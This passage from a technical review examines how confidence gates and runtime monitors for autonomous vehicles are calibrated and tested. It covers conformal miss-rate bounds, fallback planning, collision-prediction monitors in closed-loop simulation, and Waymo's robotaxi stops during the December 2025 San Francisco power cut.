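The method assumes that a new dangerous situation is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that all $N+1$ situations could have come in any order with equal probability. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ ranks, and the alarm misses it only if it ranks among the lowest $k$:

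$$\Pr(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{danger}) \le \frac{k}{N+1}$$

The strictest useful setting, $k=1$, puts the threshold at the lowest recorded score and limits the miss rate to $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of recorded failures. A 1 percent limit therefore requires at least 99 recorded failures. With fewer, the gate can guarantee that limit only by sounding the alarm every time. The method in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) needs only 99. Luo and colleagues' version has a slightly looser bound and needs 100.

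The limit on the miss rate holds even when the danger score is poor, but a poor score or too few recorded failures cause more false alarms. Luo and colleagues proved that an alarm based on the ranking of scores must have a false-alarm rate of at least $1-(N+1)\epsilon$, where $N$ is the number of recorded failures and $\epsilon$ is the permitted miss rate. With 49 failures and a 1 percent limit, the alarm would sound in at least half of all safe situations. In tests on recorded driving and robotic grasping, they measured false-alarm rates below 1 percent in many setups. At ten checks a second, a 1 percent rate would mean 360 false alarms an hour.

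The 1 percent is also an average over all the sets of failures that the engineers might have collected. If they collect 99 independent failures and set the threshold at the lowest score, the true miss rate has a 37 percent chance of exceeding 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of exceeding 3 percent. They would need 299 failures to be 95 percent sure that the true miss rate is at most 1 percent.

A car checks for danger many times during a drive, so Feldman and colleagues extend the guarantee to a whole run. They calibrate the alarm on the state in which each failed run first became unsafe. Any new run that fails also reaches such a state, and the alarm sounds there with at least the guaranteed probability. Earlier checks can only increase the chance of an alarm during the run. However, an alarm at the moment of failure counts as a success, even if it comes too late to help. To address this,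 they label a state several steps earlier as the unsafe one.

The alarm was tested on a simulated drone that crashed in 52 percent of its flights. With 25 recorded crashes and a 20 percent limit on misses, the drone had no collisions in 50 further flights. A good driving system produces failures much more slowly than this drone, so its engineers may have to rely on simulated failures that differ from real ones.

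Misses that happen together are a further concern for a company with many cars. The guarantee covers each dangerous situation separately, so the alarms in many cars could still fail at once on a foggy morning. Luo and colleagues found little correlation between misses in two driving datasets, but their guarantee does not rule out correlated misses.

### When new failures differ from the recorded ones

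Exchangeability breaks down when a car trained and calibrated in dry weather meets snow. A software update can break it as well, because a new planner may fail in different situations. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, put a term for this into their bound on missed alarms:

$$\Pr(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{perception failure}) \le \delta + \frac{1}{N+1} + \mathrm{TV}(P, P')$$

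$\delta$ is the risk setting that the engineers choose, $P$ is the probability distribution of the recorded failures, and $P'$ is the distribution of the failures the vehicle meets in use. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

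If the other two terms add up to 1 percent and the distance is 0.2, the limit on missed alarms rises to 21 percent. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound the distance tightly without further assumptions. Engineers can therefore know that snow has weakened the guarantee, but not by how much.

### Keeping a safe alternative available

An alarm is of little use if the car has no safe option left when it sounds, as might happen halfway through overtaking a truck. Sinha and colleagues address this with Fallback-Safe MPC. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a vehicle plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their version computes two plans in every cycle:

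- The normal plan heads for the goal and uses the perception network.
- The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable if the network fails. It must stay safe despite a specified amount of perception error and outside disturbance, and it must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the vehicle can remain safe without the network.

The normal plan and the fallback must start with the same action. After the vehicle takes that action, the rest of the fallback is still available, so the vehicle has a safe plan ready if an alarm sounds in the next cycle. If no alarm sounds, the software computes a new pair of plans. It can't choose a normal action that would leave the vehicle without a fallback. The safety proof assumes that perception errors stay within the specified limit until the alarm sounds, so the alarm's miss rate still matters.

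Sinha and colleagues tested the method on simulated drones and aircraft, not cars. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground, such as a busy road, where it was not allowed to land. The drone slowed down, then crossed only once it had found a fallback that reached safe ground on the far side. A comparison drone that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed came down in the strip.

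In another experiment, an aircraft taxied down a runway using a neural network trained on 40,000 camera images from clear mornings. Bad weather could set in during a run, and if an alarm went off, the aircraft braked to a stop. The team calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. With the overall failure limit set at 10 percent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 percent of the runs in which the aircraft braked would otherwise have ended in failure.

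The test runs had the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so the distance term in the bound was zero. The recovery set was also simple, because an aircraft that stops on an empty runway is safe. A car that stops in a live lane can be hit from behind, so its planner would always have to keep a safe stopping place within reach and allow for how other drivers might respond.

### Switching to worst-case assumptions

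A gate can also leave the planner running but change the planner's assumptions about other people. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) describes one such method, SODA-MPC. An ensemble of ten small networks predicts where a pedestrian will be next. While the networks agree, the planner avoids the average predicted path. When their disagreement exceeds a threshold, the planner avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 meters per second, about the speed of a short sprint.

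The threshold was set at the 97th lowest disagreement among 100 readings from ordinary pedestrians, so that about 4 percent of ordinary readings would exceed it. Engineers can calibrate the threshold this way without recording any failures. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms but not how many dangerous pedestrians the gate overlooks, whereas Luo and colleagues' guarantee limits missed alarms.

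The tests simulated a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The pedestrian crossed normally in ten runs, and in another ten began normally but ran straight at the car after 1.3 seconds, which Contreras and colleagues call "insurance fraud" behavior. SODA-MPC avoided a collision in all 20 runs and got past the ordinary pedestrian in six of ten. A version that always relied on the networks got past the ordinary pedestrian in seven of ten but hit the one who ran at the car. A version that always planned for the worst case avoided every collision but consistently failed to reach its destination.

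The gate wrongly flagged 4.4 percent of ordinary readings and caught 91.3 percent of the dangerous ones. All 20 misses came in the first two checks after the pedestrian changed direction. Two checks take about 0.4 seconds, during which the car travels about 4 meters at its starting speed of 10 meters per second.

Contreras and colleagues also tried the alarm with Trajectron++ on pedestrians in nuScenes. They again calibrated it to flag about 4 percent of ordinary readings, but this time one flagged reading was enough to mark a pedestrian's whole track as abnormal. The alarm marked 13.9 percent of 6,230 ordinary tracks and 91.7 percent of 230 tracks that they had altered to show dangerous behavior. The false alarms probably came in clusters, because independent errors would have given a pedestrian tracked for ten readings a 34 percent chance of a false alarm.

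### Returning to normal driving

SODA-MPC returns to its normal planner as soon as the disagreement falls below the threshold. In one simulation, this let it recover from a false alarm. But if the disagreement keeps crossing the threshold, a car with this rule could repeatedly brake and speed up.

Xu and Sankar reduce that risk with two thresholds. Their gate turns on when the smoothed score reaches 0.35 and turns off only when it drops below 0.25. The lower threshold can also keep the gate on for a long time. In their main test, the score never fell below 0.25 after the alarm, so the gate was still blocking sideways corrections when the replay ended.

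Fallback-Safe MPC cannot return to normal operation once it has switched to its fallback. Its calibration covers only the first perception failure in a run, and Sinha and colleagues leave the more complex statistics of resuming to future work. After a false alarm, a car with the same design would need another check, or a person, before it could continue its trip.

### A gate tested on crash videos

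Xu and Sankar tested their gate on video of real crashes. In their main case, the drift off the road described earlier, an oncoming pickup had just passed. Their score adds the language model's lack of confidence to a measure of how much the model's interpretation conflicts with the vehicle's motion. At the critical moment, the model was 51 percent confident that this was an ordinary pass, but the car was moving sideways abnormally. The score was $0.49 + 0.8 = 1.29$, high enough for a single reading to trigger the final version of the gate.

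The gate fired about 68 milliseconds after the drift began, in time for the software to suppress the sideways correction and steer the planned path back toward the lane center. The ten successful replays amount to one test, because the software makes the same decisions each time and only its computing time varies. Xu and Sankar also had no access to the car's original planner, so they used a substitute that reproduced the drift.

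The rest of the crash evidence comes from four short clips selected from a set of 801. The final gate fired before the drift began in three of them and 1.1 seconds after it began in the fourth. The first version of the gate had fired in time on that fourth clip, but only because of the scoring error that also caused its false triggers. The repaired plan did not keep the car in its corridor in any of the clips, because the car was already at the edge when the gate fired.

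The false-trigger rate is equally uncertain. The final version triggered only twice in footage of ordinary driving, or about once every three minutes, so the true rate could be anywhere from once every 24 minutes to more than once a minute. That footage also had two readings a second instead of ten, so the smoothed score took five times as long to respond and the gate was less likely to trigger. On eight minutes of highway video, the gate triggered falsely 60 times. The lane detector relied on a yellow centerline that the footage lacked, an example of calibration failing in unfamiliar conditions.

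The language model may not be necessary. Xu and Sankar compared their full score with a simple geometric rule that looks for vehicles crossing a lane, using nuScenes recordings. When both wrongly flagged 9.3 percent of harmless tracks, the rule detected 80 percent of conflicts and the full score detected 23 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the rule, because the conflict labels also depended partly on sideways motion. Even so, their work supports acting before the car commits to a maneuver more strongly than it supports using a language model to decide when to act.

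### Changing the planner instead of overriding it

Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, use uncertainty to adjust an end-to-end planner while it drives. The planner, Hydra-MDP, scores 8,192 candidate paths. Centaur takes 100 of them, sorts them into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each group. After scaling the totals to shares $q_1$ to $q_5$ that add up to one, it computes their entropy:

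$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} q_i \ln q_i$$

Entropy, $H$, is zero when one direction has the entire score and reaches 1.61 when all five have equal shares. The software calculates small changes to the network's weights that would reduce $H$, averages those changes over four earlier frames, and applies them once before the planner chooses a path. This tends to lower the score of an isolated path whose neighbors scored badly.

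On NAVSIM, the update raised the planner's total score from 90.3 to 92.6 out of 100, while its progress score barely changed, from 86.5 to 85.9. For comparison, Sima and colleagues built a conventional gate that used the same entropy measure. When uncertainty was high, it replaced the plan with the closest of 20 paths with the best average scores. Collisions became slightly rarer, but the progress score fell to 8.2 and the total score to 64.2.

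That drop probably overstates how much progress a well-set gate would lose. In a separate test of how well entropy identifies failures, a threshold of 0.8 caught 62.8 percent of the frames in which the planner failed. Failures made up 15.6 percent of all frames, and the threshold classified 73.6 percent of frames correctly. These figures imply that it flagged about 30 percent of frames and that about two-thirds of those were false alarms. Replacing 30 percent of the plans, even with plans that made no progress, would have left the average progress score above 55, so the gate in the main comparison must have intervened far more often.

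Reducing uncertainty doesn't guarantee a better decision. Sima and colleagues show one scene in which the planner was confident in a wrong choice and the update didn't change it. With the update, the total score across 229 difficult frames rose from 56.5 to 74.1, but it fell from 71.6 to 59.3 in the 11 frames that involved yielding, for example to pedestrians. All of these were open-loop tests, so they don't show how repeated updates would affect a whole drive.

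Centaur's update trains the planner to produce low entropy, so low entropy after the update is weaker evidence that the plan is safe. Engineers who also used this entropy as an input to a confidence layer would have to measure it before the update or recalibrate the layer's gate on the updated planner.

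## Do confidence gates prevent crashes in closed-loop tests?

A gate that spots dangerous plans in recorded drives may not help when it can brake the car, because braking changes what happens next. The car may stop in time, stop too late, or stop for no reason and stay there. Two recent studies let monitors brake simulated cars driven by end-to-end planners. In one, the crash rate fell by almost two-thirds. In the other, a gate based on the planner's uncertainty barely changed the driving score, and the car completed far fewer trips without a serious fault.

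### A monitor that predicts collisions

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built RiskMonitor, a small network that estimates whether a planner's current path will lead to a collision. They froze the planner, so training the monitor did not change how the car drives. The monitor takes in tokens, which are lists of numbers, from the last stage before the planner outputs its paths. One token represents the car's own plan, and others represent each road user's expected motion.

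A second version, RiskMonitor-G, also receives each road user's predicted position relative to the car's planned position at six moments over the next 3 seconds. It scores every road user separately and adds the highest score to its overall estimate, because one collision is enough to make a plan bad.

Many end-to-end planners learn partly from a penalty on paths that pass too close to other road users. Xiong and colleagues turned this penalty into a yes-or-no training label, which counts a plan as a collision if it would bring the car within 1 meter of a place where another road user actually went. On nuScenes, this label marks 7.7 percent of the plans from a planner called VAD as collisions, while VAD's own test code counts 0.35 percent. Most of the "collisions" in the nuScenes results are therefore probably close passes.

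The RiskMonitor paper compares its monitor with several others. The simplest is a rule that checks whether the plan comes within 1 meter of any road user's most likely predicted path, without learning or estimating uncertainty. Others measure general uncertainty, for instance by how far the end of the planned path moves under dropout.

For the planner UniAD on nuScenes, RiskMonitor-G had a ranking score of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for the version that used only tokens, 0.79 for the rule, and 0.64 for dropout. Measuring how far apart the paths of five separately trained versions of the planner ended scored only 0.60. The score rose to 0.82 when each of the five applied the rule to its own plan and they voted, which suggests that disagreement among networks is useful when it concerns collisions.

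### Letting the monitor brake

For the closed-loop test, Xiong and colleagues used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that redraws recorded nuScenes scenes from the car's new position as it moves. NeuroNCAP also adds a road user that the car will hit unless it reacts. This road user may be stationary in the lane, approaching head-on or coming from the side.

The test used UniAD with a final step that adjusts its plan to avoid predicted collisions. When a monitor's risk estimate reached its threshold, the car braked at up to 6 meters per second squared until it stopped, then stayed stopped for the rest of the run. Each monitor was tested only on scenes not used to train it. Each version had 1,000 runs, 50 for each of 20 setups.

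| Collision rate (%) | Stationary | Head-on | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroNCAP's own braking baseline | 9.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| UniAD without a monitor | 36.6 | 85.2 | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| UniAD with the rule-based monitor | 1.4 | 81.6 | 16.8 | 33.3 |
| UniAD with RiskMonitor, tokens only | 6.0 | 43.6 | 30.0 | 26.5 |
| UniAD with RiskMonitor-G | 0.6 | 55.6 | 14.8 | 23.7 |

NeuroNCAP's baseline brakes whenever UniAD detects an object in a corridor straight ahead. It works well for stationary objects but fails completely in the other two cases, because a vehicle coming from the side enters the corridor too late. The rule-based monitor checks ahead along the predicted paths and avoids most of those side collisions.

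The rule alone provided about three-quarters of RiskMonitor-G's improvement. Almost all the rest came from the head-on runs, where the rule helped little. Those runs used only five setups, so the result could depend heavily on the details of a few scenes. Xiong and colleagues gave margins of error for the ranking scores in these scenes, but not for the collision rates. RiskMonitor-G had a higher ranking score than the rule, 0.87 to 0.80, but the difference was within the margin of error.

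Dropout uncertainty had a ranking score of 0.50 in the same scenes, no better than guessing. Xiong and colleagues did not let it control the brakes, but a gate that used it would have had almost nothing to go on. (They applied dropout to only one layer of the planner, so a fuller version might do better.)

### False alarms in ordinary driving

NeuroNCAP can't show how often the monitor would stop a car needlessly, because every scene contains a hazard. Xiong and colleagues therefore counted alarms on 50 minutes of nuScenes recordings. They treated consecutive alarms as one event and counted an event as a false alarm if no colliding plan occurred during it or in the next 3 seconds.

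With the threshold set to allow one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor-G detected 34 to 54 percent of the collision episodes, depending on the planner. Detecting 71 to 84 percent required a threshold that allowed one false alarm every 30 seconds.

Even the stricter setting produces 30 false alarms an hour, close to the 36 that made stopping irrational in the earlier base-rate example. Xiong and colleagues note that 50 minutes of driving was too short to measure a more practical rate, such as one an hour. They don't claim that the system is ready for real cars.

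The thresholds in the braking test also allowed many false alarms. On the scenes used to set them, RiskMonitor-G flagged between 6 and 20 percent of the safe readings. At 6 percent, if errors were independent from one reading to the next, a car would get a false alarm about every 17 safe readings, and in this design the first alarm ends the trip.

The monitor is also weak on objects that UniAD hasn't detected. At a threshold that flagged 10 percent of safe plans, RiskMonitor-G caught 79 percent of UniAD's collisions with detected objects but only 18 percent of those with undetected ones. It also couldn't score 23 percent of the nuScenes frames, because UniAD was tracking no vehicle in them. It did much better on undetected objects with the other three planners, which pass weak detections on to later stages, whereas UniAD drops them. With VAD, it caught 75 percent of such collisions. How well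 a monitor works therefore depends partly on how early the planner discards information.

### An uncertainty gate that has to finish the route

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a test that penalizes needless stops. The test used Fail2Drive, a set of paired CARLA routes. One route in each pair resembles the planner's training data, and the other changes the scene in an unfamiliar way, for example by placing animals on the road. The planner was SparseDriveV2, which scores many candidate paths and picks the best.

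The tests report CARLA's driving score and a success rate. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes it without a collision, a traffic violation or a timeout, though driving too slowly and briefly leaving the lane are ignored. A car that has not finished after 180 simulated seconds fails the route but keeps 70% of the driving score it has earned.

The uncertainty monitor used the scores of SparseDriveV2's top 32 paths. It combined their entropy with the gap between the best two. It worked as follows:

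1. If uncertainty exceeded a threshold for three updates in a row, the monitor proposed slowing down along the planned path at 2.5 meters per second squared.
2. If the alarm lasted for ten updates, or the car was almost stationary, it proposed a stop.
3. After five updates below the threshold, it withdrew the request.

The *AutoAgent0* team set the threshold on 40 routes and tested on the other 160. It also built five other systems around the same planner, with the same object detector:

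- RSS, short for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, brakes when the car is closer to another road user than a set of distance rules allows.
- Two versions of MPC calculate a safer motion near the planned one. The first changes only speed, and the second also steers.
- An adaptation of AESOP, an earlier system, detects unusual scenes and asks a language model whether to drive on or head for a stopping area. A second version lets the model choose from a library of maneuvers.

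| System | Driving score | Success rate | Successful routes out of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 66.7 | 63.8% | 102 |
| With uncertainty monitor | 67.6 | 46.3% | 74 |
| With MPC, speed only | 67.7 | 48.8% | 78 |
| With MPC, speed and steering | 62.7 | 56.3% | 90 |
| With RSS | 69.5 | 55.6% | 89 |
| With adapted AESOP | 51.0 | 48.8% | 78 |
| With AESOP and maneuver library | 62.6 | 61.3% | 98 |
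| With AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 83.8% | 134 |

With the uncertainty monitor, the driving score was almost unchanged, but the car succeeded on 28 fewer routes. Each system drove each route only once, and the change in driving score could easily be noise, but the fall in success is about three times its standard error. The monitor did worst on the unfamiliar routes, where success fell from 52.5 to 32.5 percent, even though a confidence signal ought to be most useful there.

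The driving score stayed nearly constant while the success rate fell, which suggests that the car timed out on some routes where it would otherwise have collided, and stalled on others that it could have finished. But the published comparison doesn't include collision counts for this monitor, so it doesn't show whether the gate prevented crashes.

The gate failed to act in two examples. When animals crossed the road, uncertainty never reached the threshold. When a pedestrian was standing in the lane, uncertainty reached the threshold, but the warning didn't last for the required three updates, and the car hit the pedestrian. Three updates take 0.15 seconds at the planner's rate of 20 updates a second.

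### A handicap in the comparison

The team that designed AutoAgent0 also built all six alternatives, and one shared rule limited what they could do. The software replaced the original plan only if the alternative scored higher on AutoAgent0's own scale:

$$\text{score} = N \cdot D \cdot V \cdot \frac{5T + 5P + 2L}{12}$$

$N$ is 0 if the plan hits something soon and 1 otherwise. $D$ is 1 if the path ends on a driving or parking lane, one half if it ends on the shoulder, and 0 if it ends off the road. $V$ is 0 if the plan comes dangerously close to a pedestrian. $T$ is 1 if the plan keeps the time to collision long enough. $P$ measures progress from 0 to 1, and $L$ is 1 if the car ends near the center of a lane.

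An immediate stop makes no progress, so it scores at most 7/12, or 0.58. A plan that makes full progress but gets too close to another vehicle can also score 0.58. The stop wouldn't replace that plan, because a replacement has to score higher than the original. In the scene with the crossing animals, RSS generated a braking plan in time, but it didn't score higher than the original plan, so the car didn't use it and hit the animals.

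The uncertainty monitor could slow the car only when a second, rule-based score agreed, so it lacked the final say that the confidence layer defined at the start would have. Giving it that authority might have prevented more crashes but would probably also have caused more needless stops. The low success rate is therefore good evidence against this arrangement but weaker evidence against uncertainty gates in general. The result also covers only the planner's uncertainty, because the signal came entirely from the planner's path scores.

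### What rejecting a plan achieves by itself

AutoAgent0 rejects any plan that scores below 0.43 on the measure above, and does not use the planner's uncertainty to decide when to act. A second stage improves the evidence behind the score by comparing camera and lidar detections and using a vision-language model to check doubtful objects. If no plan passes, a third stage looks for a way to continue. The model picks a maneuver, such as waiting, reversing or steering around an obstacle, and the software tries different settings and checks each result. If all fail, the model receives the reasons and chooses again.

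The team added these stages one at a time and drove all 200 routes. Until they added the third stage, the car braked when no plan passed.

| System | Collisions per route | Success rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 0.445 | 63.4% | 66.5 |
| Rejecting bad plans and braking | 0.095 | 60.0% | 69.1 |
| Adding better scene evidence | 0.050 | 74.0% | 76.0 |
| Adding recovery maneuvers | 0.145 | 83.4% | 80.0 |
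| Same, with perfect scene information | 0.110 | 90.3% | 81.4 |

Rejecting plans cut collisions by 79 percent, which is strong evidence that a monitor with authority over the plan can prevent crashes. But the car succeeded on slightly fewer routes, because it often got stuck after avoiding a collision.

Better scene evidence nearly halved the remaining collisions and raised success by 14 points. It added road users that the detector had missed and removed false detections that had made the car brake unnecessarily. No other stage improved both measures, which supports improving the gate's evidence before adjusting how cautious the gate is.

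Recovery maneuvers raised success by another 9 points but nearly tripled collisions, from 0.050 to 0.145 per route. A car that drives around a blockage can hit something that a stationary car wouldn't. The full system still had two-thirds fewer collisions than the planner alone, but more than braking alone. Whether it is the better system depends on how much worse a collision is than a stuck car, which can't be determined from the driving score or the success rate.

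The threshold produces the same tradeoff within one system. The team tried several values on 34 routes with all three stages active:

| Lowest accepted score | Collisions | Timeouts | Success rate | Updates at which the plan was rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 70.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 85.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 88.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 82.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 76.5% | 4.2% |
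| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 64.7% | 8.6% |

At the strictest setting, the car never crashed, but it timed out on about a third of the routes. The differences in results between 0.40, 0.43 and 0.45 are probably noise, since those rules accept almost the same plans. Beyond a certain point, stricter settings lost several completed trips for each collision they avoided.

### The response matters as much as the alarm

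The two versions of AESOP used the same anomaly detector, language model and motion planner, and differed only in the responses available to the car. When the only alternative to driving on was a stopping area, the car succeeded on 78 of the 160 routes. With the maneuver library, it succeeded on 98, still slightly fewer than the planner with no monitor. The better responses therefore reduced the harm from a poor alarm but did not make the alarm worthwhile.

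More maneuvers help only if the system chooses well among them. When AutoAgent0 picked a recovery maneuver at random, success was 73 percent, compared with 74 percent for simple braking, and collisions were four times as frequent. Letting the vision-language model choose raised success to 77 percent. Searching for better settings added almost nothing, and so did giving the model three attempts. Success reached 83 percent only when the model also had information about why its earlier choices had failed.

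*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) also replaces a dangerous plan without stopping the car. It makes small changes to the plan's speed, heading and sideways position, then picks the safest version. On NAVSIM, the number of plans that scored zero, meaning a collision, a departure from the road or a wrong direction, fell from 653 to 340 out of 12,146, while progress rose slightly. Sural and Rajkumar also retrained the planner and did not measure the separate effect of each change, and NAVSIM is not a full closed-loop test. But the result fits the view that many bad plans need only a slight correction.

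The gains from AutoAgent0 also depended on the planner. With UniAD, the success rate rose from 32 to 69 percent. With BridgeDrive, the strongest of the three planners, it rose from 85 to 90 percent, and on the familiar routes only from 95.0 to 95.3 percent. A better planner makes fewer mistakes for a gate to catch, while false alarms do as much harm as before.

The system also has practical drawbacks. In a second simulator, with 280 dangerous events, it raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 49 to 64 percent, but the share of driving that met the comfort limits fell from 93 to 76 percent. The vision-language model takes seconds to respond. Even the ordinary planning step averaged 0.6 seconds on the test computers, while the simulated car received a new plan every 0.05 seconds. The simulator could wait for the software to finish, which would not be possible in real traffic.

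### Why the two studies seem to disagree

RiskMonitor and the uncertainty monitor measure different things, which may explain why RiskMonitor's braking looks like a success and the uncertainty monitor's looks like a failure. RiskMonitor-G was trained on examples of collisions, and it compares the plan with the expected positions of other road users. The uncertainty monitor measures indecision, which can be high when a planner is split between two safe ways around a parked van and low when it strongly favors a path that runs into a pedestrian. Dropout uncertainty, the same type of signal, also couldn't distinguish dangerous plans from safe ones in NeuroNCAP.

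The scenes also differ. Every NeuroNCAP run puts a road user in the car's way, so stopping is nearly always a good idea. In the benchmark's standard mix of runs, about 60 percent of UniAD's plans count as collisions under RiskMonitor's label. On Fail2Drive, the car has to deal with a hazard and then continue to its destination.

NeuroNCAP's collision rate also does not penalize a car for stopping needlessly or never moving again. Xiong and colleagues did not test a car that brakes at the start of every run, so it is unclear how much of the fall in the collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 percent required a monitor that could tell danger from safety. NeuroNCAP's own baseline brakes late, and its weak result shows only that late braking doesn't work.

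The studies' results look much more alike when measured the same way. The first stage of AutoAgent0 rejects plans that are likely to cause a collision and then brakes, much as RiskMonitor does. It cut collisions by 79 percent, compared with 63 percent for RiskMonitor-G. Fail2Drive also shows that the car completed slightly fewer trips. An evaluation for a taxi service on public roads needs to include trip completion, because a stopped car can cause problems of its own.

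The results of both studies therefore favor a monitor that checks the plan for collisions over one that checks the planner's confidence. Neither study supports stopping the car as the only response.

### Broader signals that never controlled the brakes

Two other monitors come closer to combining evidence, but neither controlled the car in the studies. *REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines two checks. One estimates how similar the scene is to the planner's training data, and the other predicts whether the plan will cause a collision or take the car off the road. REDOUBT flags the situation as unsafe if either check fails, on the grounds that a planner can be confident in an unfamiliar scene and can also plan badly in a familiar one, such as a left turn through dense traffic.

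In closed-loop simulations on nuPlan with four planners, REDOUBT identified 90.5 percent of the unsafe situations on average. Two methods that each made only one kind of check identified 55.3 and 65.7 percent. But the definition of "unsafe" favors REDOUBT because it includes every unfamiliar scene, even those in which the car drove without a fault. Unfamiliar scenes accounted for 89.3 of the 90.5 points. The two single-check methods were also older techniques, not REDOUBT's own checks used separately, so the difference may reflect better components more than the benefit of combining them.

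Wang, Zhou and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the combined system, but their figures for the separate checks suggest it would be high. To catch 95 percent of the collisions that were the car's fault, the plan check also had to flag 58 percent of the cases without such a collision.

One of their experiments does isolate the effect of merging signals. The plan check predicts collisions with a separate network, then takes a weighted average of that prediction and the planner's confidence in its candidate paths. Including the planner's confidence raised the ranking score for collisions from 0.72 to 0.76 in traffic that reacts to the car. This is modest evidence that uncertainty can improve a collision predictor, even though it makes a poor trigger on its own. However, the collision prediction and the planner's confidence both describe the plan, so the experiment doesn't test merging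 signals from perception, prediction and planning.

EvoEye, described earlier, merges messages from every component. At the intersection, it gave a median warning of 2.8 seconds. That would often be enough time to brake, since a car traveling at 15 meters per second can stop in 2.1 seconds if it decelerates at 7 meters per second squared. But Cheng and colleagues only recorded the alarms, so their tests don't show whether acting on them would prevent crashes.

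They also tried requiring three consecutive flagged frames, or 0.15 seconds, before raising an alarm, as the uncertainty monitor on Fail2Drive does. On the highway, EvoEye still caught all 25 collisions, but the number of safe drives with a false alarm fell only from about 42 to 39 out of 50. At the intersection, that number fell from about 26 to 18 out of 33, but the monitor missed eight of the 99 collisions instead of one. Most of its false alarms evidently last at least three frames, so the requirement removes few of them.

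Cheng and colleagues improved the monitor somewhat by retraining it on new simulated scenes similar to those it had misclassified. After six hours of finding such scenes and retraining, the monitor caught 56 percent of dangerous frames on the highway, up from 49 percent, and 75 percent at the intersection, up from 65 percent. The threshold was again chosen to flag 5 percent of safe frames. The extra scenes came from the same two types of road as the test, so the gain may not carry over to others.

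None of these studies compares a merged signal from several components with separate local signals while keeping the fallback the same. Cheng and colleagues compared EvoEye's full set of inputs with perception messages alone, but they measured only detection. Xiong and colleagues kept the braking response the same, but all their monitors used one planner's outputs, and none of the monitors that braked used an uncertainty estimate. The AESOP comparison kept the alarm the same and changed the response. A direct test would give EvoEye's two versions the same braking response and false-alarm rate on routes the car has to finish, then count crashes and unfinished trips.

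## What happens on public roads when robotaxis stop or ask for help?

Robotaxi companies rarely publish how their cars compute confidence or what the software does with it. A recall filing may describe the sequence of events and the repair, but not the scores behind the car's decision. Road incidents are therefore indirect evidence about confidence layers. They still show disruptions that a simulator leaves out, such as blocked streets, and problems that arise only when a company runs many cars at once.

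### How often the cars crash

Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Companies have to report crashes to the US government but not the miles their cars drive. Waymo discloses its mileage, which makes it possible to calculate its crash rate.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by auto insurers. The study counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer of these per mile (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), with 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers (Jacobs, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). Over the roughly 50 million miles in the study, those rates work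 out to about 64 crashes for Waymo and about 203 for human drivers covering the same distance.

The comparison has limits. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes tend to be less severe. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing and had driven few miles, its crash rate was slightly higher than the human drivers' rate. The data also end in 2024, before Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways. And a crash rate doesn't count a car that blocks an intersection for ten minutes or drives down a closed lane without hitting anything.

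### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers of the utility PG&E at one point. Traffic lights went dark along major roads, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and the city advised residents to stay home. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped at intersections and in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

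Waymo explained the stops three days later in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and then take turns. Sometimes, however, the car first requests a "confirmation check" from remote assistance staff, who answer the software's queries about difficult situations. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

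As the power cut continued, Waymo suspended the service. It told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves so they would not add to the congestion or block emergency vehicles. Rides resumed a day later, according to the Cyprus Mail.

With the confirmation check, the car plans its crossing but sometimes waits for a person to agree before carrying it out. The post leaves the trigger for these requests unclear. It could be a low confidence score or a fixed rule about certain kinds of intersection. Waymo wrote that it set up the checks out of caution in its early days, which suggests that company policy played at least some part. The post also omits how many requests there were, how many staff were on duty and how long the delays lasted, so the share of crossings that needed help is unknown.

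### When many cars ask at once

An example with invented numbers shows how such a backlog forms. Suppose a company has 800 cars in a city and 30 people who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 60 requests a minute. On a normal day each car makes one request an hour, or about 13 a minute across the fleet, which keeps about seven people busy. If the cars need help for unrelated reasons, more than 60 requests will almost never arrive in the same minute.

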